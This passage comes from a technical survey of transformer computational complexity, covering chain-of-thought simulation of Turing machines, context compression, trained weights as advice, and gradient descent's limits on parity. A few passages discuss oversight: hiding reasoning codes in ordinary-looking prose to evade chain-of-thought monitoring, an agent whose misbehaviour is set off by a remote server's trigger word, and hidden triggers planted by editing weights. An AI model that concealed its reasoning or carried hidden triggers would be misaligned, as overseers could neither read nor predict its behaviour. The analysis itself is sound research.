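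Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks of this kind. In one, the model reads a list of shuffles of five objects and must output where the objects end up. An automaton with 120 states can do this, but a single pass of fixed depth probably cannot do it for lists of every length. Models that gave only the answer mostly did no better than guessing one number out of five, while models that wrote down the result after each shuffle solved the task well, even with few layers. A third group learned to predict the same partial results but could not use them as input, and did worse than the second group. The benefit therefore came from reusing the written results and not merely from having more training examples. The test was somewhat artificial, since the researchers supplied the correct chain of results and measured whether the model predicted every next token in it.

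### How a transformer simulates a Turing machine

In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each written token records one step of the machine: the state it entered, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. The tape itself is not written out, so to produce the next token, the transformer has to work out which symbol is now under the head.

Suppose the machine's head starts at cell 0. It writes "a" and moves right, writes "b" and moves right, then writes "c" and moves left. Adding up the moves, 1 + 1 − 1, puts the head at cell 1. The last symbol written there was "b", so the head reads "b". The transformer does the same by using attention to recover the head's position from the recorded moves, find the most recent token at which the head was in that position, and copy the symbol from it. If no such token exists, the cell is blank or still holds the original input. A feed-forward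 step then looks up the machine's rule for the current state and symbol, which gives the next token.

Attention computes averages rather than sums, so at token i the head position h comes out as h/i, and two visits to the same cell produce different numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this problem with layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales a vector to a fixed length. For cell 3, the pair (h/i, 1/i) is (0.3, 0.1) at token 10 and (0.12, 0.04) at token 25. Both pairs point in the same direction, so they are identical after rescaling. Attention can then find earlier visits to a cell by selecting the best match, with a small bonus for recency to pick out the latest.

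This works with exact arithmetic, but the directions for neighbouring cells soon become almost the same. For cells h and h + 1, the match is only about 1/(2h⁴) short of perfect. At cell 100 that difference is about 5 × 10^−9, while 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10^−8 apart, so 32-bit arithmetic would not distinguish the two cells. The theorem avoids this problem by letting precision grow as a large enough multiple of log n.

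Real transformers use softmax attention, which makes this harder because it gives every earlier token some weight, in proportion to the exponential of its score. Brösamle and Eckstein show that using softmax instead of attending only to the best match adds a total error of at most 2n·e^−β, where n is the number of tokens and β is the gap between the best score and the next one. For a million tokens, a gap of 16 is enough to keep the error below 1/4. Increasing a gap of 5 × 10^−9 to 16 would require multiplying the scores by more than three billion.

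Their own construction keeps the gaps wide. Every entry of a hidden vector is −1, 0 or 1, and positions appear in binary across several entries. From time to time the model writes out the head position in binary, so it only needs to add up the moves since then. It finds the latest visit to a cell by binary search, one bit per layer. After each attention step, a small feed-forward network pushes every entry back to the nearest of the three values, which stops errors from building up. The model's depth and width have to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, but bfloat16 is then precise enough for texts of up to about 10^38 tokens.

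Small transformers were trained to write out a search procedure for solving Sudoku, to test which theory better predicts what networks learn. Models with six layers did badly on searches of up to 16,384 tokens. Raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits made no visible difference, but adding two layers fixed the problem. That favours the account in which depth grows over the one in which precision grows, at least for this task. The experiment doesn't settle whether training can find such constructions in general.

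A single softmax transformer, with weights that stay the same for every input length, can also simulate any Turing machine. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves this by simulating counter machines, which have a few counters that they can raise, lower and compare with zero. Attention is good at counting, so the transformer doesn't have to search for the position of a tape head. For general inputs, the model also needs information about how far apart tokens are; without it, the version of the model used in the proof cannot recognise palindromes. A counter machine has to store a text as a single number that grows exponentially with the text's length, and it can change that number only in small steps. According to Brösamle and Eckstein, the resulting slowdown is exponential. The theorem therefore shows that such transformers can compute anything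 a program can, but not that they can solve every problem in P in polynomial time.

Li and colleagues instead allow a different transformer for each input length. With polynomially many written tokens, constant precision and vectors of logarithmic width, their transformers can solve exactly the problems in P/poly. The model evaluates a circuit gate by gate and writes each result as a token. For example, to compute "x₂ and not x₁", it reads the two inputs, writes the value of "not x₁", and then uses that value and x₂ to write the answer. The position encoding, the vector that marks each place in the text, stores the next gate's type and the addresses of its inputs. A circuit with a million gates therefore needs about a million separately chosen encodings. Many modern transformers compute their encodings from a fixed formula, so they would have to store the gate descriptions in other weights.

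The position information is essential. Ahvonen and colleagues study transformers of the original design, in which one stack of layers processes the input and another generates the output, with fixed precision and no position encodings. If such a model never stops generating tokens, its output eventually repeats a loop in which no token occurs twice. The model can detect whether the input contains exactly five a's. However many tokens it generates, it cannot detect whether the input contains more a's than b's, or use the order of the input.

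### How many steps a problem needs

The imitation argument also gives minimum lengths for a chain of thought. If a Turing machine can imitate a transformer generating t tokens from an input of n tokens in at most about (n + t)² steps, then a problem that takes the machine at least n⁴ steps requires at least about n² tokens. For an input of a thousand tokens, that is about a million tokens, ignoring constants. Problems this hard exist within P, but the proofs of their existence construct artificial ones. For natural problems, Kolaitis and Sengupta cite Bavandpour and colleagues, who in 2025 derived lower bounds for hard-attention transformers on a range of algorithmic tasks.

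Stronger bounds usually depend on assumptions about which computations are hard to do in parallel. The repeated squaring in a time-lock puzzle is a good candidate. If k squarings cannot be done in parallel, and one pass has room for m of them in a row, the model must write at least about k/m tokens. Adding meaningless tokens does not reduce the number of steps it needs. Li and colleagues mention an experiment in which a model that wrote only dots before its answer did no better than one that answered at once. Their theory explains this, because a dot carries no intermediate result back to the bottom layer.

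This bears on whether people can follow a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues (November 2026), found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. The depth limit is consistent with that finding, because it caps the number of dependent operations in a pass, but a network may learn to use far more of its depth than it did before. A problem that takes a person ten written steps may fit into a few dozen layers, and combining results in pairs can reduce some sequences of n steps to about log n. Models can therefore get better at unwritten reasoning for some time before they reach any limit the theorems imply.

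When a long computation really is sequential, a transformer has to pass the intermediate results through the text, because information can pass through each layer only once between one written token and the next. This gives an overseer something to inspect, but the theorems don't require the text to be readable. In the Turing machine construction, every token is a code for a state, a symbol and a move, and a model could in principle hide such a code in ordinary-looking prose. A design that fed hidden vectors instead of tokens back to the bottom layer would remove the need to put intermediate results in the text at all.

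### Memory, compression and code

A prompt and its reply share one context window. If the window holds a million tokens and the prompt takes up 200,000, the model can write at most 800,000 before it has to drop some of the text, and providers often cap a single reply at far fewer. Each step of the simulated machine takes at least one token, so a plain chain of thought in this window can simulate fewer than a million steps.

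Context compression relaxes this limit. The model writes a summary of its progress, discards the rest of the text and continues from the summary. Fortnow compares this to a Turing machine, which needs only its latest configuration to continue. Brösamle and Eckstein make the comparison exact with a transformer that writes for a while, summarises the tape, the state and the head position, and then continues from that summary. Summarising after every step would use as many tokens per step as the tape has cells, while summarising rarely would let the text grow too long. If the text between summaries is about as long as a summary, the total number of tokens stays proportional to the machine's running time, and the window only has to be proportional to its memory.

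For a machine that uses 1,000 cells for a million steps, the window shrinks from a million tokens to a few thousand, ignoring constant factors. Attention also takes less computation. If each token attends to only a thousand earlier ones, a million-token text involves about 10^9 pairs of tokens instead of about 5 × 10^11.

In the Sudoku experiments, a 12-layer model that used compression and was trained on searches of at most 4,096 tokens solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which took between one and nine million tokens. All of these puzzles need about the same amount of memory, which is presumably why compression still worked on much longer searches.

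With compression, keeping a policy within polynomial time also depends on limiting the total number of tokens, not just the length of the window. A model that can reuse a window of polynomial length indefinitely could try all the assignments of a formula one after another and so solve SAT. More generally, it could solve any problem in PSPACE. In practice, running time limits the number of tokens, since trying 2^100 assignments at a billion tokens a second would take about 4 × 10^13 years.

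External memory, such as files or a database, has a similar effect. The model can store more than its window holds and fetch items when it needs them, so it resembles a random-access machine with a transformer as its processor. Merrill and Sabharwal cite earlier work by Dale Schuurmans that simulates Turing machines this way. As with compression, the policy still runs in polynomial time as long as the number of reads and writes is polynomial.

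Running code gives the largest gain in speed. A processor can do a billion additions in about a second, while a model that wrote one token per addition, at a hundred tokens a second, would need about four months. Code also makes the idealised attention of the theorems largely unnecessary, because the model only has to write a correct program and the interpreter does the sequential work. The running time of the policy has to include the program's steps as well as the tokens. A loop that counts to 2^n takes only a few dozen characters, so without a time limit on its tools, a model could start an exponentially long computation with a short output.

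These additions matter most for proofs whose hard cases are policies that require long sequential computations. A single pass may be unable to express such a policy, but a system that can write polynomially many tokens or run code can express it if it has somewhere to store the circuit or program. Polynomial time is therefore a better model than TC0 for the agents people now use.

### Answers from outside

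An AI agent may also ask a person, query a database or call another AI system. Complexity theorists model such a source as an oracle, a black box that answers any question of a given kind in one step, however hard the answer is to compute.

If the other system itself runs in polynomial time, the model still fits. A polynomial number of polynomial-time calls takes polynomial time, so one can treat a team of a thousand agents as one larger policy. The model fits less simply when the source provides something that the policy could not compute for itself, such as a password or the next bit from a pseudorandom generator with a secret seed. Fortnow's limit on predicting such generators doesn't hold for a policy that can request the next bit from a server that holds the seed. To cover such agents, a theorem of this kind needs the stronger assumption that the problem stays hard for an algorithm with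 access to the same source.

If the source's answers instead count as part of the policy's input, the policy itself stays in polynomial time, and the source's computing power enters only through the text the policy reads. An overseer faces the same difficulty under either description. Suppose an agent sends each incoming message to a remote server and misbehaves only when the server replies with a certain word. An overseer with all the agent's weights can see that the word is a trigger, but cannot tell which messages will produce it without access to the server.

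## Trained weights as stored information

A policy also uses information stored in its weights, which a long training run set before the first input arrived. Fortnow treats this stored information as advice. This is part of his larger model of machine learning, in which a trained network is a P/poly-computable distribution that gives no output too low a probability.

### Next-token prediction as a distribution

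Suppose for simplicity that tokens are single bits and that every text has n bits, where n is the size of the context window. The network reads the text so far and gives a probability that the next bit is 1. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives a probability for each complete text, so the network defines a distribution μ over all 2^n texts. For example, if the network gives probability 0.5 to 1 as the first bit, 0.8 to 0 after "1", and 0.9 to 1 after "10", the text "101" has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

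Fortnow calls a distribution computable if an efficient algorithm can find, for any text x, the total probability of x and all the texts before it in alphabetical order. Having such an algorithm is equivalent to having an efficient next-bit predictor. A text of n bits may have nearly 2^n texts before it, but they fall into at most n groups whose probabilities can be calculated from the predictor. For example, the texts before "101" begin with either "0" or "100", and these two groups have probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04. Conversely, the predictor can be recovered from the running totals. Texts with the same beginning are neighbours in alphabetical order, so subtracting one running total from another gives the probability of that beginning, and dividing two such probabilities gives the prediction for the next bit.

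The distribution is polynomial-time computable because a network can extend its limited depth by writing out its reasoning or running code. It is in P/poly because Fortnow counts the weights as advice. Softmax keeps every token's probability above zero by making it proportional to the exponential of the token's score. If all scores lie between −30 and 30, each of the 151,552 tokens in GLM-4.5's vocabulary has probability at least 2^−104, and any text of n tokens has probability at least 2^(−104n). Fortnow requires only that every text have probability at least 2^(−n^k) for some constant k.

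### Computable and sampleable distributions

A distribution is sampleable if an efficient algorithm with access to random bits can produce texts with the right frequencies. Every computable distribution is sampleable, since one can generate a text bit by bit from the conditional probabilities. The converse fails if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. If f is such a function, an algorithm can easily choose x at random and print f(x) followed by x. But anyone with an efficient next-bit predictor for these texts could invert f by giving the predictor f(x) and letting it continue. A chatbot needs this ability to continue a given text, since it has to continue from a prompt.

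*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that efficient next-token models are equivalent, up to two bits, to efficient order-preserving compressors, which give earlier codewords to texts that come earlier in the alphabet. A model that gives a text x the probability μ(x) has a loss of log₂(1/μ(x)) bits on it, and a compressor built from the model can store the text in at most two bits more than that. If one-way functions exist, there are sampleable texts that an efficient compressor that does not preserve order can compress to the theoretical minimum, while the loss of every efficient next-token model exceeds that minimum by an amount at least proportional to the length of the text.

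For example, a text might consist of 1,000 pseudorandom bits followed by the 128-bit seed that generated them. A compressor can store only the seed. A next-token model has to predict the 1,000 bits before it sees the seed, so it can do no better than guess, at a loss of about 1,000 bits. If the seed came first, the model could compute everything after it, and the loss would fall to about 128 bits.

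### Whether the weights are advice

Fortnow gives three reasons for treating weights as advice. First, training takes months and inference takes seconds or minutes, so nobody could repeat the training for every input. Second, the weights are a lossy compression of hundreds of trillions of tokens. Third, new weights give a network new abilities, so they change the algorithm it carries out.

Trained weights resemble advice in complexity theory, but advice may change with the input length, while a single trained model uses the same weights for a ten-token prompt as for a million-token one. Because its weights are constant, the model's policy is uniform. Weights count as advice only in a family of models that uses different, and usually more, weights for longer inputs.

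Fortnow compares a trillion parameters with a context window of a million tokens to show that the weights resemble polynomial advice. He places the number of weights "somewhere between a square and a cube" of the input length, though a trillion is exactly the square of a million. The exponent is lower if both are measured in bits. Fortnow puts a token at three to four bytes, which makes the window about 28 million bits. A trillion 16-bit weights hold 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or about n^1.8, where n is the window's length in bits.

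Neither exponent means much, because a single pair of numbers can fit any kind of growth. At n = 1,000,000, n², 1,000,000n and 2^(n/25,000) all equal about a trillion, and a constant could too. Estimating an exponent requires at least two models and a reason to think they belong to one series. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and a window of 1,024 tokens, and GPT-3 had 175 billion and 2,048. Between these two, the number of parameters grew almost as the seventh power of the window. Between GPT-3 and Fortnow's trillion-parameter model, it grew roughly as the 0.3 power. A reader of Fortnow's earlier blog post, *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), asked in a comment how parameters scale with the window, and Fortnow admitted that matching asymptotics with real implementations is hard.

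None of this weakens a theorem that no policy in P/poly can do some task, because P/poly contains the uniform policies as well.

### Circuits, lookup tables and long programs

Cole Wyeth argues in the essay *Paradigms for computation* that a language model is more like a massive circuit than a Turing machine. Engineers did not design the model's steps, nothing guarantees that its outputs are correct, and it may work for reasons nobody can state. He points out that circuits behave very differently from programs, since for any one input length, some circuit solves the halting problem by storing the answer for every program of that length in a table.

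Such a table has 2^n entries, so it soon becomes too large for any network. A trillion 16-bit weights could hold one for inputs of 43 bits, or about five characters of text. Some problems solvable with exponential memory need circuits of exponential size, however well the circuits are designed, and each of these problems translates easily into questions about whether a program halts. The halting problem in this form is therefore outside P/poly. The version in the introduction is inside P/poly because it has only one question per input length.

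Wyeth's stronger point is that he suspects small circuits can do many surprising things, some for reasons that depend on mathematics far beyond what people now know. Proofs can rule out very little about what such circuits can do. Fortnow observes in his post that nobody could prove that NEXP contains a problem non-uniform TC0 circuits can't solve. NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked in exponential time using exponentially long witnesses. Wyeth concludes that people may never understand how trained networks work. One commenter replied that the Turing machine is only one of many ways to understand computation, so its failure as a guide to networks is weak evidence that all the others will fail too.

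Trained weights resemble a circuit in their origin, but less so in their use. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, whereas a circuit has separate gates for every part of its input. A circuit that computes GLM-4.5 on a long text would therefore have far more multiplications than the model has weights.

The length of a description also affects how much data a learner needs. *PAC-Learning Gains of Turing Machines over Circuits and Neural Networks* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2022) studies a learner that always picks the shortest hypothesis consistent with its examples. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) hypotheses of at most L bits, and the probability that one that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs matches all m random examples is below (1 − ε)^m. About 70,000 examples are therefore enough to be 99% sure of 99% accuracy if the true rule takes 1,000 bits to describe,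 and about 69 million are enough if it takes a million bits.

Programs can have much shorter descriptions than circuits, because a loop takes the same space however often it runs. Pinon and colleagues prove that, on some problems, a learner using polynomial-time programs needs fewer examples than one using circuits, by a factor that grows almost in proportion to n. It is not known whether the factor can grow faster, and a proof that it cannot would also prove that P differs from NP. Their circuit results also hold for neural networks, but only plain ones that never reuse a weight. Transformers do reuse weights, so they are probably closer to programs in this respect. The analysis also assumes that the learner has unlimited time to find the shortest hypothesis, which is not true of any real training run.

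### Advice that comes from data

P/poly places no restriction on where advice comes from, but the weights of a real network are computed by an ordinary program. If that program runs in time polynomial in n, and another efficient program could generate its data, one could merge training into the policy, which would then train a network for each input of length n before using it. The merged policy would be a single polynomial-time program, possibly with random bits, so storing the weights saves time but makes no new problem solvable in polynomial time. Any power beyond that of ordinary polynomial-time programs must therefore come from training that takes more than polynomial time or from data that no efficient program could generate. Fortnow accepts that the training procedure is typically uniform and that calling its running time exponential would be a stretch.

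*On Bounded Advice Classes* (Marshall, Gyurik and Dunjko, 2024) analyses what a machine gains from advice produced by a more powerful but still limited machine, and names machine learning as one application. It proves that a polynomial-time machine with advice from an exponential-time machine can solve problems that it could not solve alone. The exponential-time machine can list the answers to hard questions that depend only on the input length, and the polynomial-time machine can look them up. If the machine that prepares the advice also runs in polynomial time, the class of solvable problems is just P.

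Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2020), in *Power of data in quantum machine learning*, define the complexity class BPP/samp to model the effect of data. BPP is the class of problems that polynomial-time programs with random bits can solve with a small chance of error. In BPP/samp, the program also receives a polynomial number of examples with correct labels. An efficient sampler must choose the inputs, but the labels may be hard or even impossible to compute.

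A single label can give a learner information that no program can compute in general. Suppose the task is to say whether a string has an even number of 1s, but the correct answers are reversed at every length n for which program number n runs forever. No program can solve this for all lengths. But a learner that sees one labelled string of length n can count its 1s, check whether the label is reversed, and then answer correctly for every other string of that length.

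Huang and colleagues note that nobody can obtain undecidable training data in practice. If the physical world is no more powerful than an efficient classical computer, its data cannot take a learner beyond BPP. Data from quantum experiments might, since they can produce results that no efficient classical program is known to reproduce. Ordinary text has a more modest benefit, which is that it records the results of centuries of measurement, calculation, and trial and error that a network can reuse without repeating the work.

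BPP/samp is contained in P/poly. A learner that trains on 18n independent sets of examples and takes a majority vote fails on any given input of length n with probability at most e^−n. There are 2^n such inputs, so the probability that it fails on at least one of them is at most (2/e)^n, which is less than 1. Some collection of training sets and random bits therefore gives the correct answer on every input of length n, and that collection can serve as the advice.

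Huang and colleagues left open whether the two classes are equal. Pérez-Guijarro (2024), in *On classical advice, sampling advise and complexity assumptions for learning separations*, proved that they are not. His proof uses functions that output 1 on a single n-bit password and 0 on everything else. Advice can encode the password in n bits. A polynomial number of random examples will almost certainly miss a typical password, in which case every label is 0 and the examples reveal almost nothing about the password. For every possible learner and number of examples, he finds an input length and a password for which that learner fails. He then combines these passwords into one problem that is in P/poly but not in BPP/samp.

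The separation depends on requiring a correct answer for every input. A policy that always outputs 0 is wrong on only one of the 2^n inputs, so missing the password hardly affects average performance. The password matters a great deal for hidden triggers, however, because someone who edits the weights directly can insert one that no ordinary dataset would have taught the network. Modeling the policy as P/poly allows for this possibility, which modeling it as the product of ordinary data excludes.

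If training examples may come from any distribution, their frequencies can also encode advice. For instance, the ith input can appear twice as often when the ith bit of advice is 1. Pérez-Guijarro uses this to prove that BPP/samp without its restriction on the sampler equals P/poly. His bound on the number of examples needed for q bits of advice is 1,200q³, or 1.2 trillion for 1,000 bits, so the encoding is more relevant to how the class should be defined than to how networks are trained.

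### A limit on fitting pseudorandom data

Fortnow's theorem applies to every P/poly-computable distribution. Let D be the distribution of n-bit outputs that a cryptographic pseudorandom generator produces from random seeds, and let U be the uniform distribution on n-bit strings. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(D‖μ) is the average of log₂(D(x)/μ(x)) over texts x drawn from D. It measures how many more bits of loss a model μ has, on average, than a model that matches D exactly. For U, the excess is n minus the seed length, or 872 bits for a 1,000-bit output and a 128-bit seed.

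Suppose μ fits the generator's output at least as well as the uniform distribution does, meaning that KL(D‖μ) ≤ KL(D‖U). Fortnow proves that KL(U‖μ) is then negligible, which means smaller than 1/n^c for every constant c once n is large enough. The proof compares two averages of the quantity

g(x) = log₂(1/μ(x)) − n,

which is the number of extra bits that μ needs for the text x compared with uniform guessing. Over uniformly random texts, the average of g is exactly KL(U‖μ), which is never negative. Over the generator's texts, it is KL(D‖μ) − KL(D‖U), which by assumption is zero or less.

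The two averages must also be almost equal, because otherwise an efficient test could use μ to break the generator. The test would read a text x, compute log₂(1/μ(x)), divide it by its largest possible value n^k, and answer "random" with the resulting probability. If the averages differed noticeably, it would answer "random" noticeably more often for one kind of text than for the other, which is impossible if the generator is secure. So KL(U‖μ) is at most negligibly above a number that is zero or less, and since it can't be negative, it must be negligible.

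For example, suppose a model assigns equal probability to 0 and 1 at every position except one, where it uses the earlier bits to choose a value and gives it a probability of 0.6. On truly random texts, that choice is right half the time, so the model's average loss at that position is 1.03 bits instead of 1. To bring the average down to 1 bit on the generator's texts, the model would have to be right 55% of the time. But predicting a bit of the output with 55% accuracy would break the generator, so the model has a lower average loss if it guesses uniformly at that position too.

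In *Paper Review*, a commentary on Fortnow's paper, Vinayak Pathak extends the theorem beyond uniform distributions. If some computable distribution ν is indistinguishable from D, then any computable model that fits D at least as well as ν does must be almost identical to ν. For example, if D is a distribution over server logs in which each line has a readable time and an encrypted message, a suitable ν has the same pattern of times but random bits in place of the messages. The best efficient model learns the times and treats the messages as noise. No such ν exists for texts made of pseudorandom bits followed by their seed, because a test can run the generator on the seed and compare the output with the bits. In that case, the theorem doesn't describe the best model.

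### What each assumption contributes

The proof holds for any training method, and μ does not have to be the best possible model. The proof assumes a fresh random seed for each text, because with a fixed seed the generator would always print the same string, which the weights could memorise.

Treating the weights as advice makes the theorem broader but requires a stronger hardness assumption. The test contains the model, so if the model uses advice, the generator must be secure against tests that use advice. For one fixed model with constant weights, security against ordinary efficient programs is enough.

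The floor under the probabilities keeps the test's answer a valid probability and stops rare texts from dominating the average. Without a floor, a model could give one text a probability of zero and be uniform otherwise, and KL(U‖μ) would be infinite. Fortnow handles such models by mixing in a tiny amount of the uniform distribution, and proves a slightly weaker conclusion, that the total difference in probability between μ and U is negligible. This version is safer for deployed systems, which often discard unlikely tokens before choosing one. Some proofs about language models do not cover models that give some tokens zero probability. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022), for instance, acknowledges that two of its proofs rely on softmax being strictly positive.

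The argument depends mostly on the requirement that the model's distribution be computable. A model that only had to be sampleable could pick a random seed, run the generator and print the result. It would match D perfectly and be very far from uniform.

When a model reasons before it answers, the distribution over complete texts, including the reasoning, is computable because every token has a known probability. But the probability of an answer alone is a sum over all the chains of reasoning that could have led to it, and there may be exponentially many. A model could choose a seed in its hidden reasoning, run the generator in code and show only the output, so that its visible answers would have exactly the distribution D. Fortnow relies on reasoning to reach polynomial depth and on next-token prediction to get computability, but in this case the two describe different distributions. The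 distributions are the same if the model reasons deterministically before each visible token, and approximately the same if it reasons afresh before each one from the visible text alone, since repeated runs can then estimate the next token's probability. If a system reasons once, at random and in private, the theorem limits the distribution of the whole transcript but not that of the answers people see.

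## Which polynomial-time policies training can find

Training adjusts weights in small steps and never reaches many of the policies that a network could express. No efficient method can find some of these policies, such as Fortnow's network that stores the secret key of a secure cipher. For others, of which parity is the standard example, an efficient learning method exists, but the usual way of training neural networks fails to find them.

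### Learning parity

Suppose every input is a string of n random bits, and its label is 1 if a fixed subset of the positions contains an odd number of 1s. The learner must work out the subset from labelled strings. Once the subset is known, a circuit with fewer than n gates can compute the label.

An algorithm that solves simultaneous equations also finds the subset easily. Let s₁ be 1 if the first position belongs to the subset and 0 if not, and define s₂, s₃ and so on in the same way. If 110 has label 1, then s₁ + s₂ is odd. If 011 has label 0, then s₂ + s₃ is even. If 001 has label 1, then s₃ is 1. Together, these three facts imply that s₂ is 1 and s₁ is 0. Each example gives one equation, and slightly more than n random examples almost always determine the subset. Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school, solves the equations in about n³ steps.

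For each weight, gradient descent calculates how the loss (a measure of the network's error) would change if the weight rose slightly, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Full gradient descent averages this calculation over all possible examples, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one example or a small batch at a time.

The average gradient is practically the same whichever subset of the bits defines the parity. If bits and labels are written as +1 and −1, a parity is a product of bits. The average gradient for a weight then has a part that does not depend on the labels and a part that is the average of F(x)·h(x), where F(x) is the label of x and h is a function that depends only on the current network. This average is the correlation between h and the target. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated.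 The squared correlations of h with all 2^n parities on n bits therefore add up to at most the average of h², which is at most 1 if h stays between −1 and 1. With 100 bits, the squared correlation with a randomly chosen parity is at most 2^−100 on average, so the correlation itself is typically about 10^−15 or smaller. Detecting such a small difference by averaging over random examples would take about 2^100 examples.

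The same reasoning applies to every statistical-query algorithm. Such an algorithm can choose any quantity that depends on an example and its label, but it receives only the average of that quantity, with a small error. Full gradient descent with a little noise works this way. Gaussian elimination needs the exact labels of particular strings, so it is not a statistical-query algorithm.

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, turn this into a bound on what gradient descent can achieve on any class of functions with balanced labels. They measure the class by its cross-predictability, CP, which is the squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from it, averaged over all such pairs. For parities it is 2^−n. If each step averages the gradient over m fresh examples, then

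accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (J/σ)·(1/m + CP)^(1/4).

Here σ is the size of the random noise added to each weight at each step, and J is the total size of the updates that the average gradients would produce if the labels were coin flips. When the network's size, the number of steps and the other settings are all polynomial in n, J/σ is polynomial too. With large enough batches, the accuracy on parities therefore falls towards 1/2 for any architecture and starting weights.

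A sharper version for parity shows that, for large enough n, full gradient descent fails even with up to 2^(n/10) steps and noise variance as small as 2^(−n/10). Gaussian elimination would still work with noise that small in the labels, because it could round the noise away.

Small subsets are easier to learn. If the learner knows the subset has k positions, the cross-predictability is about one divided by the number of such subsets. A set of 100 positions has 161,700 subsets of three but about 10^29 subsets of fifty. Abbe and Sandon conclude that full gradient descent with polynomial resources can learn a random parity of k positions only if k stays constant as the total number of positions grows.

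These limits hold for any starting network when the subset is chosen at random. They also hold for a particular subset of typical size when the starting weights are random, because the weights are then distributed the same way for every position, so subsets of the same size are equally hard to learn on average.

### A network built to be trained

With one example per step, m is 1 and the bound no longer excludes anything. Abbe and Sandon prove that SGD can succeed in this case, both on parity and on any other class of functions that some algorithm learns in polynomial time from polynomially many examples. For each such class, there is a polynomial-size network that SGD trains, in polynomially many steps, to almost the same accuracy as the algorithm, and the gap vanishes as n grows. The starting weights take polynomial time to construct and do not depend on which function in the class is the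 target. For any fixed c, a single starting network can work for every class that is learnable from n^c examples with n^c time per example.

The network achieves this by emulating the learning algorithm. Part of the network acts as a circuit that carries out the algorithm's steps, and some of its weights serve as memory. The hard part is writing to that memory, because the network does not receive the label as an input, and the label affects the weights only through the error.

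A toy case shows how an update can store a bit. Suppose a network outputs −1 + w·g, where the memory weight w starts at 0 and the circuit computes g, which is 0 or 1, from the example. The loss is the squared difference between output and label. If the label is −1, the output is already correct and w doesn't change. If the label is 1, the gradient for w is −4g, so an update with learning rate γ sets w to 4γg. The weight now stores g, and the circuit can read it when the next example arrives. For parity, the memory could hold the equations collected so far while the circuit performs Gaussian elimination on them. Only examples labelled 1 change the weight in this toy case, but they are enough to learn parity. For learning problems in general, the construction adds random bits to each example.

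The designer of this network has supplied the learning algorithm, and SGD only runs it. An ordinary network starts from random weights that do not implement Gaussian elimination, and the theorem gives no reason to think that it would learn parity. Abbe and Sandon do not recommend the construction for practical use. It matters for impossibility arguments because it shows that anyone who wants to prove that SGD-trained networks cannot learn some efficiently learnable task has to assume something more about the starting weights, the noise, the batches or the updates.

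Abbe and Sandon prove two negative results with such assumptions. In one, SGD fails to learn parity when each weight has about log n bits and fewer than roughly n/log n weights change per step. Changing a number of weights proportional to n per step is enough for SGD to succeed. This is roughly what we would expect if the network has to store an equation with n coefficients.

The other result is closer to ordinary training. It covers SGD with random noise added to the starting weights and to every update, and it assumes that small changes to the weights never change the loss too sharply. In ordinary training, one expects halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps to give about the same result. Under the theorem's conditions, SGD that learns parity cannot behave this way, because its accuracy falls towards 1/2 as the learning rate shrinks and the number of steps grows in proportion.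 At small learning rates the noise is much smaller than the updates, so the accuracy does not fall simply because noise swamps the gradients.

Abbe and Sandon conjecture that the noise is unnecessary when the starting weights are random. If a function's correlation with the outputs of random networks shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial, they expect both full gradient descent and SGD to fail to learn it. A proof would cover much more of what engineers do.

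### Intermediate steps in the training data

Parity becomes easy to learn if the examples include the intermediate steps. Suppose each string comes with the running parity of the bits in the hidden subset, given after every position. The running parity changes at a position exactly when the bit there is 1 and the position belongs to the subset. A random string has a 1 in about half of its positions, and it reveals whether each of those belongs to the subset. With 100 positions, 20 random strings reveal the whole subset with a probability above 99.99%.

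Gradient descent also benefits, because each running value is either a copy of the previous one or its product with a single bit. In a text of 200 tokens, there are 19,900 pairs that could form such a product, instead of 2^100 possible subsets. The product of the right pair matches the next value every time, so the correlation is now large enough to show up clearly in an average.

Eran Malach proved in 2023 that even linear next-token predictors, which are far simpler than transformers, can learn to approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, if their training data contain suitable chains of thought. These chains break the computation into steps, each simple enough for a weak learner. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in producing the chains rather than in training the network.

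For transformers, early proofs of this kind covered parity and linear regression, which a single pass with logarithmic precision can already compute. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) goes further, with tasks made up of clauses such as "b = −a" and "a = −1", where the model has to write out the value of each variable in turn. It proves that a transformer with one layer and no position encodings learns this procedure by gradient descent.

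In one version of the task, each clause shuffles a set of objects, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues. With five or more objects, the problem is as hard as any that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. Gradient descent can therefore provably find at least one policy that a single pass probably cannot compute.

How far the learned procedure extends to longer problems depends on the kind of step. If each step turns a six-position dial, exactly one turn leads from any position to any other. A model trained on problems of constant length then solves problems of length d^c, where d is the greatest length the setting allows and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If each step shuffles five objects, 24 of the 120 possible shuffles move an object from one given place to another. This ambiguity creates distractors that draw the model's attention away from the relevant clause, and the model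 solves only problems up to a constant multiple of the training length.

Self-training removes this second limit. The model solves problems twice as long as those it has trained on, trains on its own solutions, and repeats. Huang and colleagues prove that it reaches length d after a number of rounds proportional to log d. In their experiments, models trained on the dial task were almost perfect on problems much longer than those in training. Models trained on the shuffling task quickly lost accuracy as problems got longer, but several rounds of self-training brought them to the same level.

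The theorem concerns a synthetic task with a very regular structure. At each step, the model needs only its latest answer and the next clause, and the initial training data include every intermediate value. Real training often rewards only the final answer, and for parity this brings back the original problem. A chain of thought that computes the parity of a subset with even one wrong position is right only half the time, so a nearly correct chain earns the same average reward as a useless one.

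### A claimed proof that human-like AI is unlearnable

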